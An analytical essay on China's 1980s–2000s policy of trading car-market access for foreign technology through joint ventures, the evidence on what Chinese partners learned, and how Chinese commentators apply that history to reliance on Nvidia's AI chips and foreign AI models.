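# China's "trading market for technology" car policy and what it is said to teach about AI self-reliance

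## The joint-venture bargain in the car industry, 1978 to 2001

From the early 1980s China let foreign carmakers build and sell cars in the country if they did so through joint ventures, companies they owned with a Chinese partner, usually half each. The Chinese side expected to learn the trade from its foreign partners. The policy, called 市场换技术 or "trading market for technology", reached well beyond cars, but the car industry is the case people remember, mostly as a failure. Chinese officials and commentators now bring it up in debates about artificial intelligence. The argument is that if China buys its AI chips from the American firm Nvidia, or builds on foreign models, it will give up a market without gaining the technology, as it did with cars. Whether that argument holds depends on what the car bargain contained and what "technology" meant in it.

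### Trucks, and a shortage of cars

Around 1980 China's motor industry made very few cars. The First Automotive Works in Changchun, which opened in the 1950s with Soviet equipment and blueprints, built copies of a Soviet truck, and *Changing Dynamics of the Chinese Automotive Industry* (Lee, 2003) describes the industry's first thirty years as devoted mainly to trucks. Between 1976 and 1980 the country built an average of 163,530 vehicles a year, of which 3,430 were passenger cars (Jia-Zheng and Brasó Broggi, 2023, *The metamorphosis of China's automotive industry (1953–2001)*). The cars went to senior officials. As late as December 1987 the official in charge of car imports, the future premier Zhu Rongji, told a conference in Shanghai that China had more than enough medium trucks and that it lacked sedans most of all (Zhu, 2017, *Indigenizing Production of the Santana*).

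Chinese demand for cars grew before the country had the factories to meet it. Foreign tourists and businesspeople needed taxis, and government offices wanted their own cars. Harwit (2001), in *The Impact of WTO Membership on the Automobile Industry in China*, counts 1,401 imported cars in 1981 and 105,775 in 1985, despite a 260 percent duty. Vehicle imports of all kinds cost about $3 billion in 1985, when China was short of foreign currency. Harwit presents the joint ventures as China's response to this surge in imports. That can be only part of the explanation, because Volkswagen's talks with the Chinese government began in 1979, when imports were still small.

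China offered foreign carmakers access to its market, which was valuable because the state kept other sellers out. Average tariffs on finished cars exceeded 200 percent through the 1980s, according to the Hinrich Foundation (2025), a trade research body. Chinese organisations also kept control of distribution. The foreign firm brought money, machinery, kits of parts, production documents and people to train the workforce, but not in return for market access alone. Access made Volkswagen willing to sell its know-how, but when it set up a venture with the First Automotive Works in Changchun in 1991, the venture still paid a flat fee of 126 million marks, about $60 million, for ten years of licences and consulting.

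### The rules, from Beijing Jeep to the WTO

American Motors, a US carmaker in financial trouble, was the first to sign, in 1983. It contributed $16 million, half of it in machinery and equipment, and took a 31.35 percent stake in Beijing Jeep. The plant built an older jeep based on Soviet technology and the American Cherokee. Jia-Zheng and Brasó Broggi note that its next model did not come until 2001. The Cherokee never found a mass market. Output reached 26,051 vehicles in 1996 and fell to 8,344 two years later.

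Volkswagen signed a 25-year joint-venture contract in Shanghai in October 1984 and took half the shares. SAIC, Shanghai's city-owned carmaker, held a quarter, and Chinese financial institutions and a national car corporation held the rest. Peugeot followed with a venture in Guangzhou, in which the French side took 34 percent. The contract listed a research and development centre as part of the technology transfer, so the Chinese side was already asking for more than assembly in the mid-1980s. But the venture lost money, and Peugeot withdrew in 1997.

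Jia-Zheng and Brasó Broggi list the conditions for this first round of ventures. The Chinese side had to own at least half. The foreign partner could make the same model in no more than two ventures, had to pass on know-how and train staff, was supposed to produce newly designed cars for the Chinese market, and had to favour local suppliers to raise the Chinese share of parts. The works they cite date from 1994 and 1996, so the list probably describes a practice that officials later wrote down rather than a code that bound American Motors in 1983. The demand for newly designed cars, in particular, does not match well with what Beijing Jeep and Shanghai Volkswagen built.

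The slogan seems to have appeared after the practice began, and its origin is unclear. Jia-Zheng and Brasó Broggi date 市场换技术 ("trading market for technology") to 1992, the year Deng Xiaoping toured the south to support market reform, and credit it to Jiang Zemin, then the Party's leader, and Zhu Rongji. This is the earliest official use with a scholarly citation behind it, but the evidence is thin because they cite a 2018 work rather than a document from the time. Two management scholars at Fudan University, 桑 and 汪 (2000), in *关于我国“市场换技术”的一个模型* ("A Model of China's 'Market for Technology'"), instead treat trading market for technology as the country's strategy since reform and opening began.

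In 1994 the State Planning Commission, the ministry-level body that ran the economic plan, put the terms into one national policy. Premier Li Peng approved it in March and the People's Daily printed it in July, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Automotive Blueprint Published* (1994). The opening articles of the *Formal Policy on Development of Automotive Industry* (1994) call for domestic plants to meet over 90 percent of demand by 2000, and for the industry to consist by 2010 of three or four large car groups that competed abroad with products they had developed themselves.

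The State Planning Commission's *Formal Policy on Development of Automotive Industry (2)* (1994), the second part of the English text, sets out the rules for foreign partners. Article 32 required the Chinese side to hold at least 50 percent of any venture making whole vehicles or engines. Article 29 barred a foreign firm from setting up more than two ventures to assemble the same model. Later summaries often shorten this to two ventures in all, which is stricter than the English wording. Article 31 required each venture, as a condition of approval, to have its own research institute able "to develop new generation products".

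The local-content rule, which required a set share of a car's parts to be made in China, worked mostly through financial incentives. Article 43 forbade firms to rely on assembling imported kits. Article 44 offered lower tariffs on the remaining foreign parts once local content reached 40, 60 or 80 percent. Harwit, citing an interview in Shanghai, gives the duty as about 30 percent at the first level, 24 at the second and 16 at the third. Jia-Zheng and Brasó Broggi describe 40 percent as a minimum that every entrant had to promise, but under Article 44 it was the lowest level that earned a tariff discount. The difference between a requirement and a condition for a discount may have been small for a carmaker planning a factory, because Article 42 also made progress on local content a condition of state support for a second model.

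China lost part of this when it joined the World Trade Organization in late 2001. Under the terms that Harwit sets out, it agreed to end local-content requirements on joining, so it could no longer make foreign carmakers buy Chinese parts. It also agreed to cut the tariff on cars from between 80 and 100 percent to 25 percent by July 2006, and to phase out import quotas by 2005. The 1994 policy formally remained in force until May 2004, when the National Development and Reform Commission's *Policy on Developing the Automotive Industry* (2004) terminated it. The ownership limit, which meant that a foreign carmaker needed a Chinese partner, lasted longer. The state lifted it for electric cars only in 2018 and for all vehicles in 2022, according to the Hinrich Foundation.

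### The Santana

Shanghai Volkswagen's sedan, the Santana, is the best example of how the bargain worked in a factory. Volkswagen developed the car between 1976 and 1980 and put it on sale in 1981, according to *上海大眾的發展* ("The Development of Shanghai Volkswagen"), a study from Taiwan's National Chengchi University. The joint venture opened in 1985 and began by assembling the car from imported kits, each containing all the parts of one vehicle. According to the study, it started this way because it could not design or manufacture a modern car.

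The Santana's design was finished before the venture existed. It is harder to document who held the legal rights to the design afterwards. The contract terms that Jia-Zheng and Brasó Broggi report, partly from Volkswagen's archive, cover kits, training and fees, and include no transfer of the design to the Chinese side. This fits the wider conclusion a committee of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, reached in its 2003 study *Structure and Capability of China's Automotive Industry*. The committee found that the joint ventures had supplied the technology in China's modern cars without the intellectual property that would have let the Chinese partners develop their own. The Santana seems very likely to have followed this pattern, but the study does not discuss its contract.

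Volkswagen earned money on every kit, so it would never be as eager as the Chinese to replace kits with local parts. In his 1987 speech Zhu said that a kit cost $9,500 to import and the finished car was priced at $16,900, and he warned, "We can't rely on the Germans". Chinese parts then made up 12.6 percent of the car, up from 2.7 percent before 1987, when they consisted of horns, antennae and tyres. Even the 12.6 percent overstated the plant's progress, since fewer than half of those parts had replaced imports.

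The government therefore pressed the plant to use more local parts. Once Shanghai had used up the 89,000 kits already under contract, it could buy no more, and annual output could grow only in step with local content. Zhu wanted local content to reach 30 percent in 1988, 50 percent in 1989 and over 85 percent by 1990, and said the plant might have to shut if it missed these targets. From 1988 the city charged a levy of 28,000 yuan on every Santana sold and spent the money on bringing parts production to China. It also brought more than 140 parts makers, research institutes, universities and lenders into a Santana alliance. Volkswagen encouraged its foreign suppliers to form joint ventures in China.

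It worked, though later than Zhu had demanded. Harwit puts local content at 85 percent by 1993 and notes that Volkswagen took seven years to reach 75 percent, while Honda took ten in the United States. Jia-Zheng and Brasó Broggi instead give 5 percent in 1990 and 81 percent in 1996. Their 1990 figure is hard to reconcile with Zhu's 12.6 percent three years earlier. It also seems inconsistent with output, because the plant made more than 118,000 cars from 1990 to 1992 alone, well above the total number of kits it was allowed, if that limit was enforced. Harwit's dates look more reliable.

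The Santana faced little competition during this period. In June 1987 the central government ordered a halt to sedan imports, and Zhu admitted that the Santana survived only because of it. The halt was incomplete, as Harwit's import table lists 57,433 cars for 1988. Shanghai added restrictions on engine size and incentives for taxi companies, which gave the plant a safe home market in one of China's richest cities. Shanghai Volkswagen's Chinese managing director said in 1992, "If they were to open the market, we could not compete." By 1995 the company was making about half of all the passenger cars built in China.

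There was also little pressure to replace the Santana. The car, whose basic design dated from the 1970s, was still on sale in 2003, twenty-two years after its launch and eighteen after the Shanghai plant opened. Its price had fallen from 120,000 yuan in 2001 to 80,000. By then it had undergone what the National Academies' committee calls "major modifications", and newer Volkswagens were also on sale in China.

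### Making a car and developing one

The Santana's local-content figures reflect a real achievement. To replace an imported part, a Chinese supplier had to make it from scratch, in volume, and to German quality standards that Chinese producers found hard to meet. Some of these suppliers later sold parts to Volkswagen's plants in other countries. The suppliers learned how to manufacture, which meant holding tolerances, running a production line, and controlling quality and cost.

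Product development capability, the ability to design a new product, is different from the ability to manufacture one. Developing a car means deciding what it should be, designing the body, chassis and engine to work together, then building prototypes, testing them and changing the design when they fail. A supplier can copy a bracket exactly without knowing why it has that shape, and a venture could in principle reach 100 percent local content without employing anyone who could design the next model. The National Academies make the same distinction, listing design processes and systems engineering, along with patents and trade secrets, among the knowledge the Chinese partners had not received.

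As early as 1994, the year of the national policy, *CKD 方式与技术形成* ("Kit Assembly and the Formation of Technology") by 夏, 沈 and 邹 compared Shanghai Volkswagen with South Korea's Hyundai and argued that kit assembly was acceptable only as a first stage on the way to independent development. The policy's drafters evidently agreed, since they asked for a research institute in every venture. But their tariff discounts rewarded local content, which officials could count, and gave ventures no extra reward for using their institutes.

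Lee thought that limits on foreign ownership, together with weak competition, had slowed technology transfer and the growth of design skills in China. Brazil offers some support for the point about ownership. Volkswagen owned its Brazilian subsidiary completely, and the National Academies' committee rated the subsidiary's development capability second only to Volkswagen's in Europe. Brazilian engineers had done much of the work on earlier versions of Volkswagens that were later sold in China. But the committee also found that little intellectual property passed into Brazilian hands. Full foreign ownership brought design jobs to Brazil but did not produce a Brazilian carmaker comparable to Volkswagen, so the same result in China would not have satisfied the government.

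General Motors' venture with SAIC, formed in 1997 and owned equally by the two companies, was the most ambitious attempt to get design work inside a jointly owned company. It had an engineering arm, the Pan Asia Technical Automotive Center, which *Stumbling Toward Capitalism* (Chang 2011) lists as a division of Shanghai General Motors. Its cars were more advanced than the Santana, and the National Academies' committee judged the Buick Century to be level with current international technology. The plant made 23,290 cars in 1999, its first full year, but they were still General Motors' designs. In 2004, by the Hinrich Foundation's figures, 98 percent of the cars that SAIC and its joint ventures produced were General Motors or Volkswagen models, and only 2 percent had been developed in China. Because these figures cover only the cars produced, they may understate what the centre's staff had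 learned by then.

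## Did the policy fail? The debate and the evidence, 2001 to 2026

After China joined the World Trade Organization, people argued over whether the Chinese partners in the joint ventures would ever design their own cars, and whether the joint ventures were helping or preventing this. When China joined, few people doubted that the joint ventures could make cars. Chinese vehicle output doubled in the three years to 2002.

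### The case against the joint ventures

The fullest Chinese argument that the policy failed is the policy study *发展我国自主知识产权汽车工业的政策选择* ("Policy Choices for Developing a Car Industry with China's Own Intellectual Property"). It dates from late 2003 or early 2004, when the government was still drafting the car policy it issued in May 2004. The scholars Lu Feng and Feng Kaidong probably wrote it. *Rapid Growth Amid Failed Policies* (Kim, 2017) lists their 2004 study among those that judged China's car policy one of the country's worst industrial-policy failures.

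Officials had expected Chinese firms to import a design through a joint venture, learn to make its parts, and then design cars independently. According to the study, learning to make parts does not teach a firm to design cars, because a firm learns to develop products only by developing them. The study also argues that the local-content drive destroyed design skills that China already had. First Automotive Works (FAW) had developed the Hongqi limousine by itself in 1958, but in the early 1980s national leaders told it to stop making the car, which they considered outdated and too heavy on fuel. Carmakers then put their money and engineers into replacing imported parts, and merged their design departments into the units that did this work. The study does not count the engineers or projects lost. The industry probably had limited design experience to lose, since it had built only a few thousand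 cars a year.

The study is more convincing on why engineers inside a joint venture learned so little about design. Whoever pays to develop a model holds the right to approve its design, and so controls later changes. In the study's hypothetical example, Shanghai General Motors could not sign a drawing that put a Chinese engine into a Buick, because General Motors' headquarters held that right. Foreign partners would not even let Chinese engineers correct design errors. A firm that copies a rival's car can learn more, because it has to alter the design to suit the parts and machines it can get. Each alteration causes problems elsewhere in the car, which its engineers then have to understand and fix.

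Protection made the arrangement comfortable for both partners. In April 1996 a Santana cost 137,500 yuan in Shanghai, which the study estimated was 66 percent above the international price. Government offices bought many of the cars and paid little attention to the price. The Chinese partner could make good money from its share of the profits, while the foreign partner gained by keeping an old model on sale. Beijing responded by letting in more foreign carmakers, and Volkswagen brought in newer models such as the Passat and the Polo but still controlled their design.

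Yet some of the knowledge did spread. Yin Tongyao, who ran the new carmaker Chery, had come from FAW's joint venture with Volkswagen, and many of his engineers had worked for FAW or for Dongfeng, another large state carmaker. Geely, a private firm, relied on Toyota engines made in Tianjin to put its first car into volume production. These were spillovers, knowledge that reached firms other than the one that paid for it. According to the study, this knowledge reached Chery and Geely because they were developing their own cars and had a use for it.

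Lack of money does not seem to be the main reason the partners didn't develop their own cars. Industry insiders told the study's researchers that FAW had paid Volkswagen about €180 million for the technology of a single product. A leading German design company quoted one of the independent Chinese carmakers €70 million for an entirely new model. The two prices may not cover the same work, but they suggest that a large state carmaker could afford to develop a car. The study attributes the difference to courage and confidence. This explanation is weak because it is based on a handful of firms that had already made progress, and because the partners had a financial reason to hold back.

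### What a partner stood to lose

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese partner earns 50 a year from its joint venture. If it designed a car and sold it under its own brand, the car would earn 30. But some buyers would choose that car over the joint venture's models, and the partner's income from the venture would fall by 40. The partner's total income would therefore fall by 10, to 40. A firm with no joint venture would gain the full 30 from the same car.

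The partner can therefore choose not to launch the car even if it has the skill to make it. It would launch the car if rivals were going to take the 40 anyway, because the car would then add 30 to whatever was left. The government's limits on entry to the industry kept rivals out, which weakened the pressure on the partners to develop cars. Kim points out that Geely, Chery and BYD got in only by breaching those limits.

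FAW's accounts fit this pattern. A 2012 report by China's National Audit Office, cited by Kim, found that FAW had invested little in independent research between 2008 and 2010, that its own-brand cars were not very profitable, and that its profits came mainly from joint ventures. The figures don't show whether FAW was unwilling or unable to design good cars of its own, because a firm that was bad at designing cars would have had similar accounts.

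Foreign partners had their own reasons to limit what they taught. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025), a theoretical paper, models the bargain as a continuing exchange and finds that more technology transfer can be sustained when the foreign firm cares more about future earnings. It contrasts two of SAIC's partners, General Motors, which reportedly withheld its more valuable clean-energy technology, and Volkswagen, which appeared more willing to share work on electric and self-driving cars. This suggests that the same ownership rule could produce different amounts of learning, even at the same Chinese firm.

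Beijing tried to get the partners to develop their own brands. In 2004 it made this an explicit goal and offered tax incentives for research. In 2006 a national science plan put 自主创新, usually translated as "indigenous innovation", at the centre of technology policy. Li and Lazonick define the term as improvements in a country's productive capabilities that build on learning from abroad and enable its firms to compete globally. SAIC launched its Roewe brand and FAW its Besturn brand in 2006, and Dongfeng followed in 2009.

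These brands did not end the dependence. In 2012, former machinery minister He Guangyuan compared the joint ventures to opium, saying Chinese carmakers had become addicted to them. About thirty years after the first foreign carmakers arrived, Tham wrote in an article for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business that domestic brands were still losing ground to foreign ones.

### Measuring the spillovers

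Defenders of the policy point to a wider set of gains. Bishop (2007), in *Why did China Benefit from a Joint Venture Policy?*, argues that Shanghai had benefited enormously by many measures, even though much of its foreign investment came through joint ventures, which some economists expected to produce inefficient industries. Broader statistical evidence, not limited to Shanghai or cars, supports this view. *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* uses Chinese administrative data to compare how firms changed over time. Foreign investors tended to pick partners that were already large, productive and innovative, which would make joint ventures look better than they were. After allowing for this, the study still finds gains for the partners and for other Chinese firms.

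Car parts suppliers seem to have gained too. Those that sold to at least one foreign brand were about 16.7 percent more productive than those that sold only to domestic brands, according to *Essays on the Role of Knowledge in Recent Chinese Development*. The critics could accept all of this, since a supplier can become very productive while making parts that another company designed.

*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on the carmakers themselves. It uses surveys by the market research firm J.D. Power, which asked buyers of new cars in China about faults and satisfaction between 2001 and 2014. The economists looked at what each car was relatively good at, because the Chinese partners had no own-brand cars before they formed joint ventures and a simple before-and-after comparison was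 therefore impossible. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance made cars with strong engines, and Toyota's with FAW made fuel-efficient ones. If knowledge passed through ownership ties, Brilliance's own cars should have had relatively good engines and FAW's own cars relatively good fuel economy.

Bai and colleagues found that when a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models in the same class scored on average 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models did. Faults in the partners' own cars fell by 375 per 100 vehicles between 2001 and 2014, from 498 to 123. The economists calculated that the ownership ties account for 31 of the 375, or 8.3 percent, on top of anything that all Chinese firms learned from having foreign carmakers in the country. The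 8.3 percent figure is unchanged in the version that the American Economic Review published in 2025. The effect appeared only for joint ventures formed before 2000, and it was clearest after more than ten years of partnership.

People who changed jobs seem to have carried much of this knowledge. Among the LinkedIn users who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27 percent went to that venture's own partner, about three times the share expected if moves were random. But nearly three-quarters went to other Chinese firms, as Yin did when he left for Chery. Bai and colleagues treat this evidence as suggestive, since LinkedIn covers only some of the workforce. Formal transfers were negligible. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licences that involved carmakers or their subsidiaries, 27 came from a joint venture.

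One of their checks, a household survey, also complicates the incentive example. Most buyers did not treat joint-venture cars and the partners' own cars as close substitutes, and the joint-venture cars cost much more. A partner's cheap car would therefore have taken much less than 40 from its venture. The conflict becomes serious when the partner builds a car good enough to compete with the venture's models, which is the kind of car the policy was supposed to produce.

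Sabrina Howell judged the policy more harshly in *Joint Ventures and Technology Adoption* (2018), describing it in the subtitle as one that "backfired". She studied how carmakers responded to China's 2009 fuel-economy standards, which a firm could meet by adopting better technology or by making lighter, less powerful cars. She compared how Chinese and foreign brands' models changed after the standards took effect, and then compared Chinese firms with and without joint ventures. Chinese brands moved towards less powerful, cheaper cars, with torque and price falling by more than a tenth relative to foreign brands. This shift was largest among firms with joint ventures, although their foreign partners had the technology they needed.

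The two studies conflict on whether a foreign partner was good for a Chinese firm's own cars, but they measure different things. Bai and colleagues measure faults and owners' satisfaction, and a weak, cheap car can still be reliable. Howell measures what kind of car a firm chose to build when regulation forced the choice. Bai and colleagues also subtract each model's overall quality to isolate what it is relatively good at. If easy profits from a joint venture made the Chinese partner less ambitious about every aspect of its cars, the subtraction would remove that effect too. The 8.3 percent is therefore best read as an estimate of the knowledge that passed between partners, not as a measure of whether a Chinese firm was better off for having one.

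Neither study measures product development capability directly. Nam (2010), in *Foreign Direct Investment, Intra-organizational Proximity, and Technological Capability*, comes closer, drawing on 25 interviews with managers, engineers, officials and others. Nam describes "passive" learning, in which the foreign partner decides what, when and how the Chinese partner learns. Production capability improved because both sides wanted well-made cars, but the ability to run a development project or to innovate remained largely undeveloped. The interviews cannot show how large these effects were, but they offer a plausible way to reconcile the statistical results, which is that the Chinese partners learned to make better cars while gaining little control over which cars to make.

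### Electric cars

The 1994 policy had aimed for a few large groups to be competing abroad by 2010 with cars they had developed themselves, and the partners failed by that standard. The Chinese industry as a whole then did far better than the critics had feared. Tesla built a factory in Shanghai without a Chinese partner after the state lifted the ownership limit for electric cars. The policy study had warned that an industry still dependent on joint ventures would lose its independence once such protection ended. Instead, foreign brands lost much of the market. They still had about three-fifths of passenger-car sales in 2020, but by one count joint-venture brands had only about 30 percent in 2025. BYD, which began as a battery maker, overtook Volkswagen as China's best-selling car brand in 2023.

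Technology also began to move from Chinese firms to foreign ones. In 2023 Volkswagen agreed to pay about $700 million for roughly 5 percent of Xpeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, and to develop models with it for the Chinese market. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, bought about a fifth of Leapmotor, another Chinese electric-car maker. Volkswagen, Peugeot and Jeep had been the foreign brands in the three ventures from the 1980s, and all three now belonged to companies that were investing in Chinese electric-car makers.

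The policy study argued that car technology was cumulative, that no important substitute for the existing product had appeared, and that a latecomer could not skip the experience it lacked. Electric cars weakened that argument, because batteries, motors and software replaced the engines and gearboxes in which foreign firms had decades of experience. The older joint ventures had taught China little about the new technologies, so trading market for technology contributed little to this part of the country's success. BYD knew about batteries before it made cars, and the Chinese government subsidised electric vehicles heavily.

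But an electric car also needs a sound body, brakes and seats, and a factory that can build it in large numbers with few faults. The joint ventures had trained many of the suppliers and engineers who could provide these. J.D. Power found that the gap between domestic and international brands in China shrank from 396 problems per 100 vehicles in 2000 to 13 in 2017, before electric cars took over much of the market. Chinese firms could already build cars close to foreign quality when they entered the electric market.

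It is still uncertain how much of this the joint-venture requirement achieved. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?* (Choi and Shin, 2025) presents a model of many industries in which China catches up more slowly without US joint ventures. Bai and colleagues, however, leave open what would have happened if China had never adopted the policy. Suppliers and engineers might have learned as much from wholly foreign-owned factories, and foreign firms might have brought better technology to plants they controlled. The presence of foreign carmakers probably helped the later Chinese winners, but the evidence that this help depended on compulsory joint ventures is much weaker.

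The pattern of success among Chinese firms supports the same conclusion. Geely acquired a foreign carmaker's technology by buying Volvo from Ford in 2010. Dustmann and Zhang (2025), who studied China's system of credits for fuel economy and electric cars, found that established carmakers held back from offering high-quality electric models because these would take sales from their existing cars, while newcomers offered better ones. The reasoning is the same as in the invented example, except that the income at risk came from a firm's existing cars, not specifically from a joint venture.

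SAIC, which had large ventures with both Volkswagen and General Motors, is the strongest evidence against the idea that partnership alone was enough. Its total sales fell from about 7 million vehicles in 2018 to about 4 million in 2024 as those ventures shrank, and its own brands did not replace the lost sales. SAIC still seems to have learned something, since Audi, Volkswagen's luxury brand, agreed in 2024 to develop electric cars for China jointly with it. However, Nam traces much of SAIC's more active learning to its purchases abroad, which included the assets of the British carmakers Rover and MG and a majority stake in South Korea's Ssangyong.

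## From cars to chips and AI models: the argument in China, 2016 to 2025

### A rule about core technology

On April 19, 2016, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a meeting of officials, scientists and business people in Beijing that 市场换不来核心技术, roughly "the market cannot be traded for core technology". The sentence contradicts the old slogan, 市场换技术, and begins with the same three characters. The English version of his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (2016) doesn't show this similarity, because it translates the sentence as "Market exchange does not bring core technology". Xi added that money could not buy core technology either, and that China would have to develop it through its own research.

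Xi turned a disputed verdict on one policy into a general rule. He did not mention cars in this passage or cite any other case as evidence, though anyone who knew the slogan would have recognized the reference to the car policy. The rule was broad, because he counted as "core" any basic or general-purpose technology, "trump card" technology, and anything advanced or disruptive.

Xi also differed from the car critics in worrying mainly about supply, whereas they had complained that Chinese partners never learned to design. He said that an internet company that relied on foreigners for critical components, however large, was like a house built on someone else's foundation and might collapse at the first blow.

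Xi left more room for imports in the speech than that one sentence suggests. He described two camps, one that wanted to shake off foreign technology completely and one that wanted to build on it, and called both a little too absolute. He asked officials to work out which technologies China could import if they were secure, which it could import and improve, which it could develop with others, and which it had to develop alone. Both sides in a later argument about American AI chips could therefore quote him.

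People repeated the sentence about the market more than the qualifications. Wenhui Bao (2016), a Shanghai newspaper, reported four days later that entrepreneurs and scientists were saying that neither market access nor money could obtain truly core technology. Xi emphasized self-reliance more in 2018, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center*, an analysis from a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy. With new American limits on technology ties expected, he toured high-tech sites and praised what China had achieved in isolation during the Cold War.

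### Writers who name the cars

Explicit comparisons between the car policy and AI chips are hard to find. The closest is by Lu Feng, the Peking University political economist who probably co-wrote the policy study against the car joint ventures. In December 2022, two months after Washington introduced broad controls on chip exports, Lu compared the car and chip industries in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*.

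Lu writes that in the 1980s and 1990s the government brought in several fairly advanced chip production lines through joint ventures. The lines did not give Chinese firms capabilities of their own, and the firms could not keep up as the technology changed. One of these projects, known as 909, did better after it turned to independent development, and it grew into the chipmaker Huahong. Lu's account applies the car study's argument to chips, including the claim that a firm can import a production line without learning how to design its next product.

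Lu then used electric cars as his example of success. He argued that state support for them worked because independent Chinese carmakers had begun to emerge more than twenty years earlier, and only firms that already developed their own products would try a new technology. Chip firms had received at least as much support but remained "scattered sand". China had a company in almost every segment of the industry, but each bought from and sold to foreigners. Lu thought a base of capability mattered more than the current level of technology, so he wanted the state to build production lines that used only Chinese equipment and materials, starting with chips at 28 nanometres, several generations behind the best.

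Lu was writing about integrated circuits in general, though. He mentions AI chips only in passing and does not use the phrase 市场换技术. Feng Kaidong, the policy study's other probable author, also wrote about chips, and he and Yin Li drew lessons from telecom equipment and semiconductors in *China's Innovative Enterprises at the Frontiers* (2022). The two debates are linked partly because the same scholars took part in both.

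He Pengyu, who studied under Lu, uses a different precedent in *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.* (2025): Japanese pocket calculators. American chipmakers neglected that market in the 1960s and 1970s, so Japanese calculator firms turned to domestic suppliers and pushed them to cut prices and improve quality, which later helped Japan overtake the United States in memory chips. In the introduction to the essay's English edition, Kyle Chan, then a researcher at Princeton, compares AI with cars. He likens the AI company DeepSeek, which found ways around American restrictions, to the Chinese carmakers that got around their weakness in petrol engines by switching to electric cars. His comparison is about leapfrogging and does not involve the joint ventures.

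In July 2025 Hao Min wrote for Huanqiu, the Chinese site of the *Global Times*, that the chip contest followed almost the same logic as China's early effort to make optical glass. In the 1950s Western countries charged enormous prices for key optical equipment and refused to sell much of it at all, so researchers in Changchun built their own furnace and made China's first optical glass by the end of 1953. But China made that glass because it had no good alternative. The example is little help in deciding what to do when a foreign company is eager to sell, as was the case under the car policy and with Nvidia in 2025.

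Most of the well-known critics of dependence on Nvidia do not mention cars in their arguments. They include the commentators Hu Xijin and Xiang Ligang and the computer scientist Ni Guangnan. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, Ni warned that foreign concessions would be short-lived unless China controlled the whole chip supply chain. These critics' reasoning often resembles the case against the joint ventures, but the resemblance does not show that they borrowed from it.

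### How buying is supposed to lead to dependence

Together, these writers describe a process that starts with Chinese chipmakers losing orders because Chinese companies buy better foreign chips when they can. Wu Zihao, a chip executive and former engineer at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, estimated that Chinese cloud companies wanted at least 4 million AI chips in total. He gave the figure in a commentary that the newsletter ChinaTalk translated in *H200s Sale* (2025). Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer, shipped 70,000 to 80,000 chips in 2025. Huawei shipped between 500,000 and a million of its Ascend chips, but mostly to buyers in a government-led programme to replace foreign technology, where Nvidia could not compete.

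However, a Chinese chipmaker loses a sale to Nvidia only if it could have delivered the chip. At SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, reportedly only 20 percent of the chips made on the relevant process were usable, compared with 60 percent at TSMC. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein expected no real growth in Chinese capacity until about 2027. Until then, imports would largely fill orders that nobody in China could have filled. Wu accepted that the effect on Chinese chipmakers might be small at first, but he worried about the longer run.

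A chip company that loses sales also loses chances to improve, because engineers find many of a chip's faults only when customers run real work on it. A Chinese policy report from 2011, *利用市场资源促进自主创新* ("Using Market Resources to Promote Indigenous Innovation"), had already called the home market a strategic resource for this reason and described it as the best place to test a technology. Xi made the same point in 2016, when he said that new Chinese products would naturally have problems and that makers could fix them as people used them. Lu gives the example of AMEC, a Shanghai company that built China's first chip-etching machines. Mainland chipmakers would not buy them, and AMEC could produce them on an industrial scale only after it had sold some in Taiwan.

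Chinese chip designers control their own designs but lack customers, while the car joint ventures had plenty of customers but no control over the design of their cars.

Dependence then deepens, much of it through software. AI models do their arithmetic with small programs called operators, each of which handles a job such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia and thousands of outside developers have spent years writing and tuning operators for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. These do not run on Huawei's chips, which use Huawei's own platform, CANN. A company that switches from Nvidia to Huawei has to replace or rewrite the operators, check that its models still give the right results and retrain its staff.

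The longer a company uses Nvidia's chips, the more it costs to switch. For example, a company might save 20 million yuan a year by using Chinese chips but have to spend 30 million rewriting its code (these figures are invented). It would recover the money in eighteen months. If it stayed with Nvidia for two more years and doubled the amount of CUDA code it relies on, rewriting would cost 60 million and take three years to pay off, by which time the chips may be due for replacement. Each time the company decides, staying with Nvidia makes sense for it, even if the whole industry would have been better off moving to Chinese chips together.

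Chinese state media have taken up this argument. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?* (2026), a Georgetown University survey of Chinese commentary, Wang and Delach cite a warning from a July 2025 *People's Daily* interview that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock customers in. Wu thought that dependence on Nvidia's software might be irreversible. Commentators at Wu Xiaobo Channel, a business outlet, expected Chinese platforms to catch up in another two or three years, which would make the problem serious but temporary.

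Lock-in is also weaker for running a finished model (inference) than for building one from data (training). Training can require thousands of chips at once, and engineers find it hard to mix Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones in the same pool. Inference needs less computing power, and Chinese chips can already handle much of it. Wu Xiaobo Channel reports that inference used 57.6 percent of the AI chips in Chinese data centres in 2024 and training used 33 percent. Chinese chip designers could therefore find customers and gain experience in more than half of the market without first matching Nvidia at training.

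At the end of the process the supplier can raise its price, attach conditions or stop selling. This happened to Chinese users of American AI in 2024 and 2025, first with models and then with chips.

### OpenAI's block and the H20

OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in China, but Chinese developers had been using its models through its programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model. In June 2024 the company told them that it would block their access from July 9, which gave those who had built products on its models a few weeks to find another supplier. The block showed that an American supplier could withdraw at short notice, but it was weak evidence that customers were locked in. Changing models is usually much easier than changing chips, because an application mostly sends text and gets text back.

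Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within American export limits, and DeepSeek optimised its models for it, according to *Ball Game's Over*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 exports without warning. Large Chinese companies had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s early that year, and the halt left part of those orders unfilled. On July 15 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said during a visit to China that sales would resume, because Washington had indicated that it would soon grant the licences. Asia Times reported brief applause in China, along with concern that Chinese firms would come to rely too much on foreign AI chips.

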